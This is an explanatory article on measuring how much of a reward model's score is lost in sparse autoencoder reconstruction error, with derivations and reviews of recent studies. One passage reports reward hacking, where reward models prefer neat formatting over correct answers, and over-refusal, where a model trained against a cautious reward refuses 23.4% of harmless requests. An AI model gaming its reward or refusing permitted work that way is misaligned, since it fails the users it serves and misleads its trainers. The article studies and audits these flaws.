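# How much of a reward model's judgment is lost in sparse autoencoder reconstruction error

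## Reward models, sparse autoencoders and reconstruction error

A reward model is a language model with a head that outputs a single number scoring how good an answer to a given prompt is. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), AI developers use these scores as a stand-in for human judgment to train other language models. The model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely.

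A reward model outputs a score with no explanation. To find out what drives the score, researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that approximate a model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. People can often attach a meaning to an entry, such as "refuses a harmful request". The part of the activity that the SAE leaves out, called the reconstruction error, may also affect the score, and inspecting the entries would not reveal this. How much of a reward model's judgment lies in the reconstruction error is an open question, and the answer limits how far anyone can rely on inspecting the entries.

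### How a reward model is made

The starting point is a pretrained language model. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, layer by layer, a vector of up to several thousand numbers for each token. The vector at one layer is the token's activation. An ordinary language model ends by projecting the last activation onto its whole vocabulary in order to predict the next token. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual conversion: developers put a small linear head in place of the vocabulary output, and this head turns the final activation of the last token into a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, writes the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

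$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}}(x,y) + b_r$$

Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final activation, $b_r$ is a constant, and $w_r$ is the head's weight vector, also called the reward direction. Everything the model has computed about the answer affects the score only through this projection. A single head is the common design, but some reward models are more elaborate. ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf studied, combines 19 objectives with weights that depend on the prompt.

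The training data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one of them marked as preferred. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$ and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual human choice:

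$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

with $y_c$ the preferred ("chosen") answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. At a gap of 2 the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13, while a gap of −2, with the wrong answer ahead, costs 2.13.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. Reward models also use different scales. Across four kinds of preference pair, Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 units in one Skywork reward model and 0.02 to 0.10 units in ArmoRM. An error of half a unit would be minor in the Skywork model but at least five times the average gap in ArmoRM, so any figure for lost reward should include the typical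 gap for comparison.

This loss does not distinguish good reasons for a preference from bad ones, so a reward model can lower it by rewarding any property that tends to accompany preferred answers. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reward models can score a factually wrong answer with neat Markdown formatting above a correct answer in plain text. Training a language model against such scores rewards good formatting over correctness. Researchers call the exploitation of these flaws reward hacking. In an experiment in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained in the ordinary way against a reward model that favoured caution refused 23.4% of plainly harmless requests. Further training that penalised the internal features behind the excess reward reduced this to 8.2%.

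### From an activation to a few features

An SAE takes one activation $x$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and processes it in three stages.

The encoder multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant to each result. This gives one provisional number for each of the $M$ dictionary entries, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used 16,384 entries, eight times the length of the activation vector in the small reward model it studied.

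Next, a sparsity rule sets nearly all of these numbers to zero. Early SAEs relied on a penalty on the total size of the numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain the drawback: the penalty also shrinks the numbers that survive, so a property that is clearly present may register only weakly. Three later rules avoid or reduce this:

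- TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and drops the rest.
- JumpReLU keeps every number above a threshold, which training sets separately for each entry.
- Gated SAEs use one computation to decide whether an entry is on and another to decide how strongly.

An entry of the dictionary is a feature, and the number that survives the rule is the feature's strength $f_i$ on that token.

Finally, the decoder adds up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, together with a constant vector:

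$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small. JumpReLU SAEs add a penalty on the number of active features, while TopK SAEs fix that number in advance. The directions normally have length one. According to the documentation of *Llama Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, without this constraint the network could shrink its strengths and lengthen its directions to compensate.

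This loss does not include the reward, so it gives no extra weight to the part of the activations that the reward head uses. Beigi and colleagues added a second term, the squared difference between the score computed from $x$ and the score computed from $\hat{x}$. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) uses the reward in its main set-up only to choose the text, 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. Sun and colleagues used the existing Llama Scope dictionaries, made for the original language model, inside reward models that other developers had built from it, and trained no SAE themselves. Results about "SAEs on reward models" therefore come from SAEs trained in different ways, and a dictionary made for the original model should fit less well wherever reward training has changed the activations.

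### Measuring what the reconstruction misses

The reconstruction error is the vector $e = x - \hat{x}$. To express its size across a whole dataset, researchers use the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over tokens. A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0. One that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1, the baseline that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) also uses to normalise its errors. The companion measure is $L_0$, the number of active features per token.

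As a toy example, suppose activations have three numbers and average to zero, and one token has $x = (4, 3, 1)$. An SAE with $K = 2$ activates a feature pointing along the first axis with strength 4 and another along the second axis with strength 3. The reconstruction is $(4, 3, 0)$ and the error is $(0, 0, 1)$. The squared error is 1 and the squared length of $x$ is 26. If every token had these same values, the FVU would be 1/26, or about 4%, at an $L_0$ of 2. Even with an FVU this low, a reward head that put most of its weight on the third number would lose most of its score.

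Allowing more active features lowers the reconstruction error but leaves more features to interpret. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) aimed for an $L_0$, the number of active features, between 10 and 150 in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. Shi and colleagues fixed $L_0$ at 64. Sun and colleagues counted 34 to 50 active features in the first ten layers of a reward model.

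FVU can also mislead for a reason that has nothing to do with rewards. In many language models a few tokens carry enormous values, known as massive activations, and these can place nearly all of the variance along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the FVU is then a lopsided weighted average,

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

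with $w_1$ the share of variance along the dominant direction. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B that share is about 99.9%. SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on it explained 99.96% of the total variance, yet they missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions combined.

How much this matters for reward models depends on the dictionary and the layer. For Llama Scope and the first Gemma Scope, both of which researchers have applied to reward models, Delisle and Tan found that the total FVU and the FVU outside the dominant direction were within about 5% of each other. For Gemma Scope 2, the FVU outside the dominant direction was roughly twice the total. In Pythia-1.4B, the only model they examined at its final layer, the dominant direction held 11% of the variance at that layer, compared with 93–94% at two earlier layers, so an SAE placed just before a reward head may be less exposed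 to the problem. But even where massive activations cause no distortion, FVU measures only how well an SAE reconstructs activations. McDougall and colleagues make this point and also report a replacement test, which measures how much the model's output changes when reconstructions replace the real activations.

### How features get their labels

A trained SAE provides directions and strengths but no labels. Because a dictionary holds thousands of features, researchers use a language model to name most of them. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran their model over a set of preference pairs, recorded the passages on which each feature fired, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe what the passages had in common. One feature, with a small positive weight in the score, was titled "Calculations and programming". Its passages included a molar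 mass, a remark about reusable code and a growing exponential. GPT-4o's fuller description adds "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme", which suggests that short titles can be imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues did not get a description for every feature, because some features almost never fire and their dataset was limited.

To check a feature's description, one can test whether it predicts where the feature fires. McDougall and colleagues gave a model the description and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it to pick the ones where the feature fires. Delisle and Tan ran a similar test on the 100 features whose removal most harmed a language model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the descriptions for Pythia-1.4B scored 0.55 when a Qwen model wrote them and a Mistral model checked them, and 0.67 with the roles reversed. Removing the dominant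 direction before training the SAE raised these scores to 0.73 and 0.74. So the features whose removal does the most harm can be among the worst described, at least in models with massive activations.

Shi and colleagues report a more reassuring result for reward models. They had people and GPT-4o rate 500 features for relevance to safety on a five-point scale. The two ratings were identical for over 80% of features and never more than two points apart. But the people and GPT-4o saw the same sample passages, so their agreement shows that GPT-4o reads those passages much as a person would, not whether the passages represent everything that activates the feature.

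### What an audit of labelled features involves

An auditor ranks the features by their effect on the reward, reads the labels of the top-ranked ones, and judges the reward model by what those labels describe.

Beigi and colleagues ranked features by reward alignment, the dot product of a feature's direction with the reward direction. Multiplying this by the feature's strength on an answer gives its contribution to the score in reward units. They then looked for features whose contribution was at least two standard deviations above normal on answers already known to be reward hacking. Shi and colleagues instead ranked features by how much more they fire on preferred answers than on rejected ones. This is easier to compute at a middle layer, where no single projection yields the score, but it measures association with the preference rather than effect on the reward, so a feature could rank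 first without affecting the score.

In the reading step, GPT-4o summarised the 100 passages that most strongly activated each feature Beigi and colleagues had selected. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22 features in four groups: verbose elaboration, redundant restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a reward that favoured caution, they found 19, covering refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Judging the features is then easy, since few people would want a reward model to favour padding.

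This example is limited evidence for two reasons. Beigi and colleagues analysed a substitute reward model, which they trained to explain how RLHF had changed a language model's behaviour, rather than the original reward models. The substitute's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals' scores. They also needed about 100 to 500 hacked answers to start from, so somebody had to know roughly what the flaw looked like.

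Concluding that a reward model has no bad features requires much stronger evidence than finding one, because it assumes that everything that affects the reward appears on the ranked list of features, whereas finding a bad feature requires only that the feature be real and correctly described. An audit based on the list can miss information that affects the reward in several ways. The information may be in the reconstruction error, which has no features to rank. It may belong to a concept that the dictionary represents badly, either because a narrower feature fires in some cases where a general one should (absorption) or because several narrow features share the concept, each too minor to rank highly (splitting). The right feature may also rank highly but be unlabeled or mislabeled.

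McDougall and colleagues state that SAEs introduce error and miss some features, and they list as an open problem how much is missing and how much it matters in practice. Nadaf proposes measuring this directly for reward models by adding up the contributions of the top-ranked features and checking how much of the variation in reward on new answers they account for. *reward-lens* includes the code for computing those contributions, but Nadaf had not yet run the experiment.

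## How a reward score divides into features and error

At a reward model's final layer, the division of a score between features and reconstruction error needs no approximation. The head is linear, so any way of writing the final activation as a sum is also a way of writing the score as a sum. The final activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus the error, $h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$. Multiplying each part by the reward direction gives

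$$r = \sum_i f_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) \;+\; w_r^\top e \;+\; \big(w_r^\top b_{\text{dec}} + b_r\big)$$

Each feature contributes its strength times its reward alignment. The error contributes $w_r^\top e$, in the same reward units, and anyone who has the model and the SAE can compute this number for any answer. The terms in brackets are the same for every answer, so they cancel within a preference pair. Writing $\Delta$ for "preferred minus rejected", the reward gap is

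$$\Delta r = \sum_i \Delta f_i\,(w_r^\top d_i) + w_r^\top \Delta e$$

In the earlier toy example, the SAE reconstructed a token's activation $(4, 3, 1)$ as $(4, 3, 0)$. Suppose this token is the last one in the preferred answer and the reward direction is $(0.5, -0.5, 1)$. The two features contribute 2 and −1.5 and the error contributes 1, so the score is 1.5. If the rejected answer ends in the activation $(2, 4, 0)$, the SAE reconstructs it exactly and the score is −1. The features supply 1.5 of the 2.5 gap between the scores and the error supplies 1, so an auditor who added up only the feature contributions would miss 40% of the gap.

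Published versions of this formula leave out the error. Nadaf writes the feature split with an "approximately equal" sign and no error term, and the scorecard that Beigi and colleagues used to audit their substitute reward model contains only feature contributions and a constant. Their training did shrink the missing term, because they added a penalty to the SAE's loss equal to $(w_r^\top e)^2$ times a weight. They do not report how much of the score remained in the error after training. Nadaf says that even the full set of features leaves "a small fraction of the reward variance" unexplained, but gives no measurement.

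### The error's share of the reward gap

A single pair can be unusual, so the useful quantity is an average over many. One natural definition of the error's share is

$$S_e = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta r,\; w_r^\top \Delta e)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta r)}$$

$S_e$ is the slope of the line that best predicts the error's contribution from the gap. If $S_e$ is 0.3 and one pair's gap is one unit wider than another's, the error accounts for 0.3 of that unit on average. Replacing the error term with the sum of feature contributions gives the features' share, and the two shares always add up to 1.

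The share can still be negative or exceed 1, because the features' part of the gap, $A$, and the error's part, $E$, can have opposite signs. The table shows four invented cases.

| Var(A) | Var(E) | Cov(A, E) | Var(gap) | Error's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.45 | −33% |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 133% |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0% |

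In the second row, the features overstate the gap and the error term offsets the excess. In the last row, the share is zero, but the standard deviation of the error's part is still 58% of the gap's. The features then give the true gap plus noise unrelated to it, so adding them up would put some close pairs in the wrong order. A small share is therefore reassuring only if the error term is also small in absolute size.

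One useful check is how often the features alone favour the same answer as the full model, meaning that the reward gap computed from the features has the same sign as the full model's. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which explains the scores that language models give to tokens, uses a similar criterion. It counts a reconstructed score as adequate only if it has the right sign and lies within 50% of the exact value.

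The covariance also ignores anything that is the same for every pair. If the gaps average 6 units with a standard deviation of 3, and the error contributes exactly 2 units to each gap, the covariance is zero and so is the error's share. Putting the two answers of each pair in random order, instead of always subtracting the rejected one, fixes this. The average gap and the average error contribution then become zero, and the share becomes $\mathbb{E}[\Delta r \cdot w_r^\top \Delta e]/\mathbb{E}[(\Delta r)^2]$, which in this example is 12/45, or 27%.

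Nobody appears to have published the share of an ordinary reward model's score that comes from SAE reconstruction error. The closest figure comes from *SelectTTRL* (2026), which selects training questions for a language model. It scores each question by the cosine between an activation and a direction associated with correct answers, then splits that score exactly into contributions from the SAE's features, its constant vector and its reconstruction error. The average score differed by 0.052 between five high-scoring and five low-scoring questions from a 2024 mathematics competition. The features contributed 47.6% of that difference, the constant vector −4.8% and the error 57.2%.

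The error made up much less of the scores themselves, about 26% in the high group and 13% in the low group. An SAE can account for most of a score and still miss most of the difference between two scores, and a reward model's training depends only on differences. The 57% comes from ten questions and a direction that is not a reward head, so it is not an estimate for reward models, but it shows that the error isn't necessarily minor.

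Nadaf's proposed experiment, which adds up the contributions of the top-ranked features, would come close to supplying the missing number. If the total accounts for only 70% of the variation in reward even with every feature included, the other 30% lies in the error. Nadaf called this the next high-priority experiment, but the library's version 1.0.0 page, also by Nadaf, reports no result from it. No later run on the Skywork model or ArmoRM seems to have appeared by December 2026. Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Nadaf estimates that training one SAE takes 8 to 24 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

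### The final normalisation

One step of the forward pass complicates the algebra. Most reward models normalise the final activation before the head projects it. In Llama-type models, which include the Skywork model and ArmoRM, the normalisation divides the activation by its root-mean-square size $s(h)$ and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The constants can go into the reward direction, giving $\tilde w$, but $s(h)$ differs from answer to answer. For an SAE trained on activations before this step, the score is

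$$r = \frac{1}{s(h)}\Big(\sum_i f_i\,\tilde w^\top d_i + \tilde w^\top b_{\text{dec}} + \tilde w^\top e\Big) + b_r$$

This division is exact only if the normalisation factor $s(h)$ is computed from the true activation. Feeding the reconstruction through the normalisation would replace $s(h)$ with $s(\hat h)$. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction and makes up 10% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction is about 5% shorter than the activation. The normalisation then scales the reconstruction up by about 5%, so the change in score reflects both lost information and a change of scale.

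The SAE's constant vector also stops cancelling, because the normalisation divides it by a different size for each answer. The −4.8% in *SelectTTRL* arises for the same reason, because the cosine divides by the length of each activation. Training the SAE on activations after the normalisation avoids both problems. Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of the reward direction for analysis but leaves it in place when computing actual scores, and accepts a small mismatch between the two.

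ArmoRM's reward direction varies by prompt because the weights on its 19 objectives depend on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt and therefore a reward direction, so the split holds for each pair if one recomputes the direction for each prompt. For summary results, Nadaf's library instead uses the average of the 19 objective directions, which makes feature contributions approximate for ArmoRM even at the final layer.

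### Why a low FVU guarantees little

FVU adds up the error over every direction in the activation, but the score depends on only one. Suppose the final activation has 4,096 numbers, as in the Skywork model, and a total variance of 4,096, or an average of 1 per direction. Let the variance along the reward direction, scaled to length one, be 0.5. An SAE that dropped this direction entirely would lose all variation in the score, but its FVU would rise by only 0.5/4,096, or about 0.012 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

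Now hold FVU at 10%. The total error variance is 409.6, or 0.1 per direction if it is spread evenly. The error variance along the reward direction might be that average, 0.1, which is 20% of the reward's variance. It might also be 0.4, which is 80%. The other 4,095 directions can absorb the difference of 0.3 without any visible change. In general,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(w_r^\top e)}{\operatorname{Var}(w_r^\top h)} = \text{FVU}\times\frac{q}{p}$$

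where $p$ is the activation variance along the reward direction relative to the average direction, and $q$ is the same ratio for the error. In the example $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 1 or 4. When the error and the reconstruction are uncorrelated along the reward direction, this ratio is also the error's share of the score's variance.

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations has some tendency to leave the reward direction in its error. Each feature lowers the training loss by the variance it recovers, so capturing a direction with variance 5 lowers it ten times as much as capturing one with variance 0.5, and only a few dozen features can be active on each token. If the reward direction has little variance, training does little to preserve it.

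But the reward direction may well have high variance. Reward training lowers its loss by widening score gaps, which tends to spread activations along this direction. If $p$ were 10, an evenly spread error at 10% FVU would equal only 1% of the reward's variance. Computing $p$ requires only the head and a sample of activations, but neither Nadaf nor Beigi and colleagues report it.

FVU can overstate the damage from reconstruction error as well as understate it. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes SAEs whose reconstructions had sizeable error but gave better next-token predictions than the original activations. It attributes this to the SAE suppressing a part of the activation that was almost at right angles to the direction that affected the prediction.

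### Training an SAE to preserve readouts

A reward head is a linear readout, a set of weights that turns an activation into a number. Deshpande (2026) proved in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that two SAEs with equal reconstruction error and sparsity can preserve different readouts.

Deshpande's readouts differ from a reward head in that they are fitted afresh to each set of activations. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be $n$ activations, and let $y$ hold a target number for each. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, produces the predictions $K_X y$, where

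$$K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1} X^\top$$

Fitting a new readout to the reconstructions $\hat X$ gives the predictions $K_{\hat X}\,y$. The distortion for this target is the squared distance between the two sets of predictions.

The proof uses only two activations of two numbers each. Deshpande constructs two reconstructions that each get one number wrong by 0.5, a different number in each case. Both have a squared error of 0.25, one active feature per activation, and the same distortion averaged over all targets. But at $\lambda = 0.5$ the first reconstruction has a distortion of 0.037 on one target and none on the other, while the second has the reverse, so the error, sparsity and average distortion can't be used to tell which target is distorted.

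Deshpande's training method adds the distortion to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\|X-\hat X\|^2}{\|X\|^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\|(K_X-K_{\hat X})\,Y\|^2}{\|K_X Y\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

where $Y$ is a sample of random targets. The reconstruction term has to stay because the distortion is zero for any rotated copy of the activations: a refitted readout can undo a rotation. A reward head keeps its original weights and cannot, so a rotated copy could give it quite different scores.

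Random targets that weight all directions equally do not help a weak signal much. Deshpande shows this in a simplified setting where the only limit on the reconstruction is the number of directions it can keep. Omitting a direction of strength $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2$ to the ordinary reconstruction loss and $\big(\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+n\lambda)\big)^2$ to the distortion term. Both penalties increase with $\sigma^2$, although the second levels off at 1, so minimizing either one keeps the strongest directions first.

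Extra weight on chosen targets can change which directions the SAE keeps. With $n\lambda = 1$, a direction of strength 4 outranks one of strength 0.5 by 8 to 1 under reconstruction loss and by 5.8 to 1 under the distortion term. With a weight above 5.8 on targets tied to the weaker direction, the SAE would keep that direction instead. This can protect a faint reward signal only if whoever trains the SAE names the reward as a target.

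In a synthetic test with such a named set of targets, the method cut the median distortion on those targets by about 24%, from 0.1755 to 0.1332, without increasing reconstruction error. It beat ordinary training in all ten repetitions.

Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on a real language model, GPT-2 small, using equally weighted targets and 100 million tokens each, with 16,384 features and about 32 active per token. Distortion on new text fell by 10.6–11.4%, and reconstruction error fell slightly, by 0.06–0.31%. Of a large set of random targets, 67–69% became materially better and 9–10% materially worse, while the rest could not be clearly classed as either. A heavier weight on the distortion term reduced distortion by about 24% but increased reconstruction error by 7%.

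These gains did not carry over reliably to the model's own fixed weights. When Deshpande put the reconstructions back into GPT-2, its predictions on ordinary text were slightly closer to the original model's than with the standard SAEs. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower on a task where the model must pick which of two names correctly completes a sentence. In a separate comparison on a Pythia model, the method also failed to concentrate recognisable concepts into fewer features.

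For a reward model the target is a single known head with fixed weights, so the squared penalty that Beigi and colleagues used addresses the problem more directly than a term for refitted readouts. But an SAE could satisfy this penalty with one feature that points along the reward direction and whose strength tracks the score. The error's share would fall to zero, and the only label for that feature would be something like "good answer". A low error share is necessary for a feature-based audit of the score, but someone still has to check which features lowered it.

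### Why earlier layers need replacement tests

The reward splits exactly into feature and error terms only where the reward head acts directly on the activation, and SAEs may work poorly there. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann trained SAEs on six layers of a reward model with about seven billion parameters. SAEs at later layers were generally harder to interpret, and the one at layer 20, the last layer they tried, left a very high fraction of variance unexplained. They suggest that late activations, especially in a reward model, may not be a sparse sum of features. An auditor may therefore have to choose between a layer where the split is exact and one where the features are usable.

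Nadaf used the reward direction at earlier layers to trace when a preference forms. He projected the activation at every layer onto $w_r$ and recorded the depth at which the gap first reached half its final size. In the Skywork model this happened at about 0.90 of the depth for helpfulness, safety and correctness and 0.93 for verbosity, or roughly the 29th of 32 layers. In ArmoRM it happened earlier, at 0.64 to 0.78 on average, and the depth varied much more between pairs.

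Through most of the Skywork model, then, less than half of the final gap appears along the reward direction. The information that decides the score must already be in the text's activations, but mostly along other directions, which later layers convert into reward. An SAE error at layer 16 can therefore change the score even if it has no component along $w_r$.

Nadaf also tested whether this kind of projection identifies the parts of the model that affect the score. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. The final activation is the sum of the initial token vector and the outputs of all 64 sublayers, so projecting each of these onto $w_r$ divides the score exactly among them. This method, called direct attribution, uses the same algebra as the feature split, with sublayers in place of features.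 Nadaf compared it with patching, which runs the model on the preferred answer, replaces one sublayer's output with its output on the rejected answer, and records how the score changes.

The attribution and patching rankings did not agree. In the Skywork model, the rank correlation between them was −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety, with a mean of −0.256. In ArmoRM, the correlations ranged from −0.282 to 0.125, with a mean of −0.027. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLP sublayers ranked highest by attribution, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units. The first MLP sublayer ranked highest by patching, at 30.3 units, and patching the late ones had almost no effect.

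These numbers come from one preference pair per dimension, and the patching has a problem that probably exaggerates the disagreement. Nadaf attributes the weak late effects to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when one sublayer changes. Nothing can compensate for a change to the last MLP sublayer's output at the last token, because only the normalisation and the head follow it, so the score must change.

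The likelier cause is that Nadaf's code copies activations position by position only over the length the two answers share. When the preferred answer is longer, the copying stops before its last token, so patching the final sublayer has no effect, regardless of what that sublayer contributes. The 30-unit effect at the start of the model is almost five times the average helpfulness gap of 6.4, so patching there probably garbles the answer more than it turns a good answer into a bad one.

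The case against direct attribution at earlier layers does not depend on these correlations, though. Let $G$ be everything the model does between layer $\ell$ and the score. Replacing an activation $h$ with its reconstruction $h - e$ changes the score by

$$G(h) - G(h-e) \approx \nabla G(h)^\top e - \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top H e$$

with $\nabla G$ the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. At the final layer, with the normalisation held fixed, $G$ is linear, the gradient is $w_r$ for every answer and the second term vanishes. At an earlier layer the gradient differs between answers, so no fixed direction can stand in for it. The second term need not be small either: at an FVU of 10% the error is typically about a third as long as the activation's deviation from its average.

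Evidence from language models supports this. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a linear probe that distinguishes true from false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing features on both lists changed 13–27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for an equal number chosen only for alignment and 1% for random ones.

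This result is evidence against projecting features from a middle layer onto $w_r$, but not against reward alignment at the final layer, because the head produces the score there, whereas the model never uses a probe's output.

FVU also does not indicate which SAE will preserve behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B on three simple language tasks. A higher FVU did not go with more errors in the predicted direction of an effect. The rank correlation between the two was between −0.11 and −0.01 across 1,800 prompt-level measurements per task. In *ReSAE* (2026), a new kind of SAE explained less of the activations' variance than standard ones, yet preserved the model's predictions better when reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

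What remains is to run the model on the reconstructions and look at the score, as Sun and colleagues did when choosing between two sets of SAEs for their reward models. If $\Delta\hat r$ is the reward gap computed with reconstructed activations at layer $\ell$, the error's share becomes

$$S_e^{(\ell)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\Delta r,\;\Delta r - \Delta\hat r)}{\operatorname{Var}(\Delta r)}$$

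which equals the earlier definition at the final layer when the normalisation keeps its true scale. The replacement has to cover every token, because attention in later layers can carry information from any of them to the last one. The test also yields only a total. Since $G$ is not linear, the effects of single features no longer add up to the score, and an auditor who wants to know what one feature contributes has to remove that feature and run the model again.

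## Tests that put reconstructed activations into reward models

In March 2026, Sun and colleagues tested whether a reward model still works when reconstructions from the Llama Scope SAEs replace its activations. They needed the test for SteerRM, their method for making reward models less sensitive to formatting by switching off SAE features, without retraining. SteerRM takes its features from the Llama Scope SAEs, which were built for the base language model, so they first had to check that these SAEs also work in a reward model.

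### What the SteerRM test measured

The test used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with 32 layers, and text from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. At each layer, Sun and colleagues replaced the activations with reconstructions from the matching SAE, which had 131,072 features, and reported the absolute change in the score, $|r(h) - r(\hat h)|$.

The difference ranged from 0.65 to 1.14 units across the first ten layers, numbered 0 to 9. After layer 9, the squared reconstruction error grew by orders of magnitude, the number of active features spiked erratically, and the score change became highly variable. Sun and colleagues therefore confined SteerRM to the first ten layers.

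### How large a one-unit change is

Nadaf found average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 units in a Skywork reward model. The score change on a single text is between 7% (0.65 out of 9.4) and 25% (1.14 out of 4.5) of those gaps.

This comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Nadaf used version 0.2 of the Skywork model and Sun and colleagues used the original release, and the two may score on different scales. Formatting may also affect their scores differently. The original release clearly scores formatted answers higher, while version 0.2 scored them lower in Nadaf's test of only two pairs.

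The texts differ as well. Nadaf's gaps come from RewardBench, which consists of preference pairs. Sun and colleagues use WildChat, which has no preferred and rejected answers, and describe their inputs as user queries. If those queries had no answers attached, the reward model was scoring a kind of text it was not trained to score.

The largest uncertainty is that Sun and colleagues measured score changes for single texts, while an auditor needs to know how much the score gap between two answers changes. That depends on how the two answers' score changes are related. The table shows the change in the gap for three simple cases.

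| Score changes of the two answers | Average change in the gap | Relative to gaps of 4.5–9.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0% |
| Independent, normally distributed around zero | 0.9–1.6 | 10–36% |
| Equal and opposite | 1.3–2.3 | 14–51% |

If reconstruction lowered every score by one unit, it would do no harm, because the gap between any two answers' scores would stay the same. Some of the change probably cancels between two answers to the same prompt, since they share the prompt's tokens and often much of their wording. But the published figures are absolute differences, which omit the sign, so we can't use them to work out how much cancels or the error's share of the gap. Repeating the test on preference pairs and keeping the signs would provide both.

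An average gap also obscures the effect on pairs with similar scores. A one-unit change can easily reverse a gap of half a unit but cannot reverse a gap of nine. Auditors most need to know what made one response score higher when the scores are close.

### Good reconstructions come before the judgment forms

Layer 9 is about 30% of the way through the Skywork model. Nadaf found that the preference becomes readable at about 90% of the depth, so the layers that the Llama Scope SAEs reconstruct well come much earlier.

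The early-layer result is still informative because later layers get all their information about the text from the activations at layer 9. A modest score change there means that the SAE keeps most of what the rest of the model needs. At that depth, this is mainly basic information about the text. Sun and colleagues found most of the features that respond most reliably to Markdown in layers 1 to 3, where they fire on asterisks, headings and list markers. At layer 9, the model has not yet computed whether the answer is correct, safe or useful, which it can do in the remaining 22 layers.

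Reconstruction at layer 9 could therefore preserve the score even if an auditor could learn little from the features about how the model reaches it, because the features would describe the text and the model would turn that text into a preference in later layers. The features at layer 25 or 29 might describe the judgment, but the only available evidence on these SAEs is that reconstruction at those layers changes the score unpredictably.

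### Why the later layers fail

Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to reward training. They say the base model and the reward model represent tokens and text structure similarly in early layers, while later layers hold patterns specific to each model.

The account is plausible because two rounds of training separate the Skywork model from the model the SAEs were trained on. The first produced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which follows instructions, and the second turned that model into one that scores responses. The Skywork model's late layers are also no longer used to predict the next word.

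But another of their results fits this account poorly. They ran the same SAEs on the base model, and the squared error and number of active features closely matched those on the reward model. If the match holds in the later layers too, the SAEs deteriorate in the same way on the base model, which they were made for, so reward training cannot be the main cause of the deterioration.

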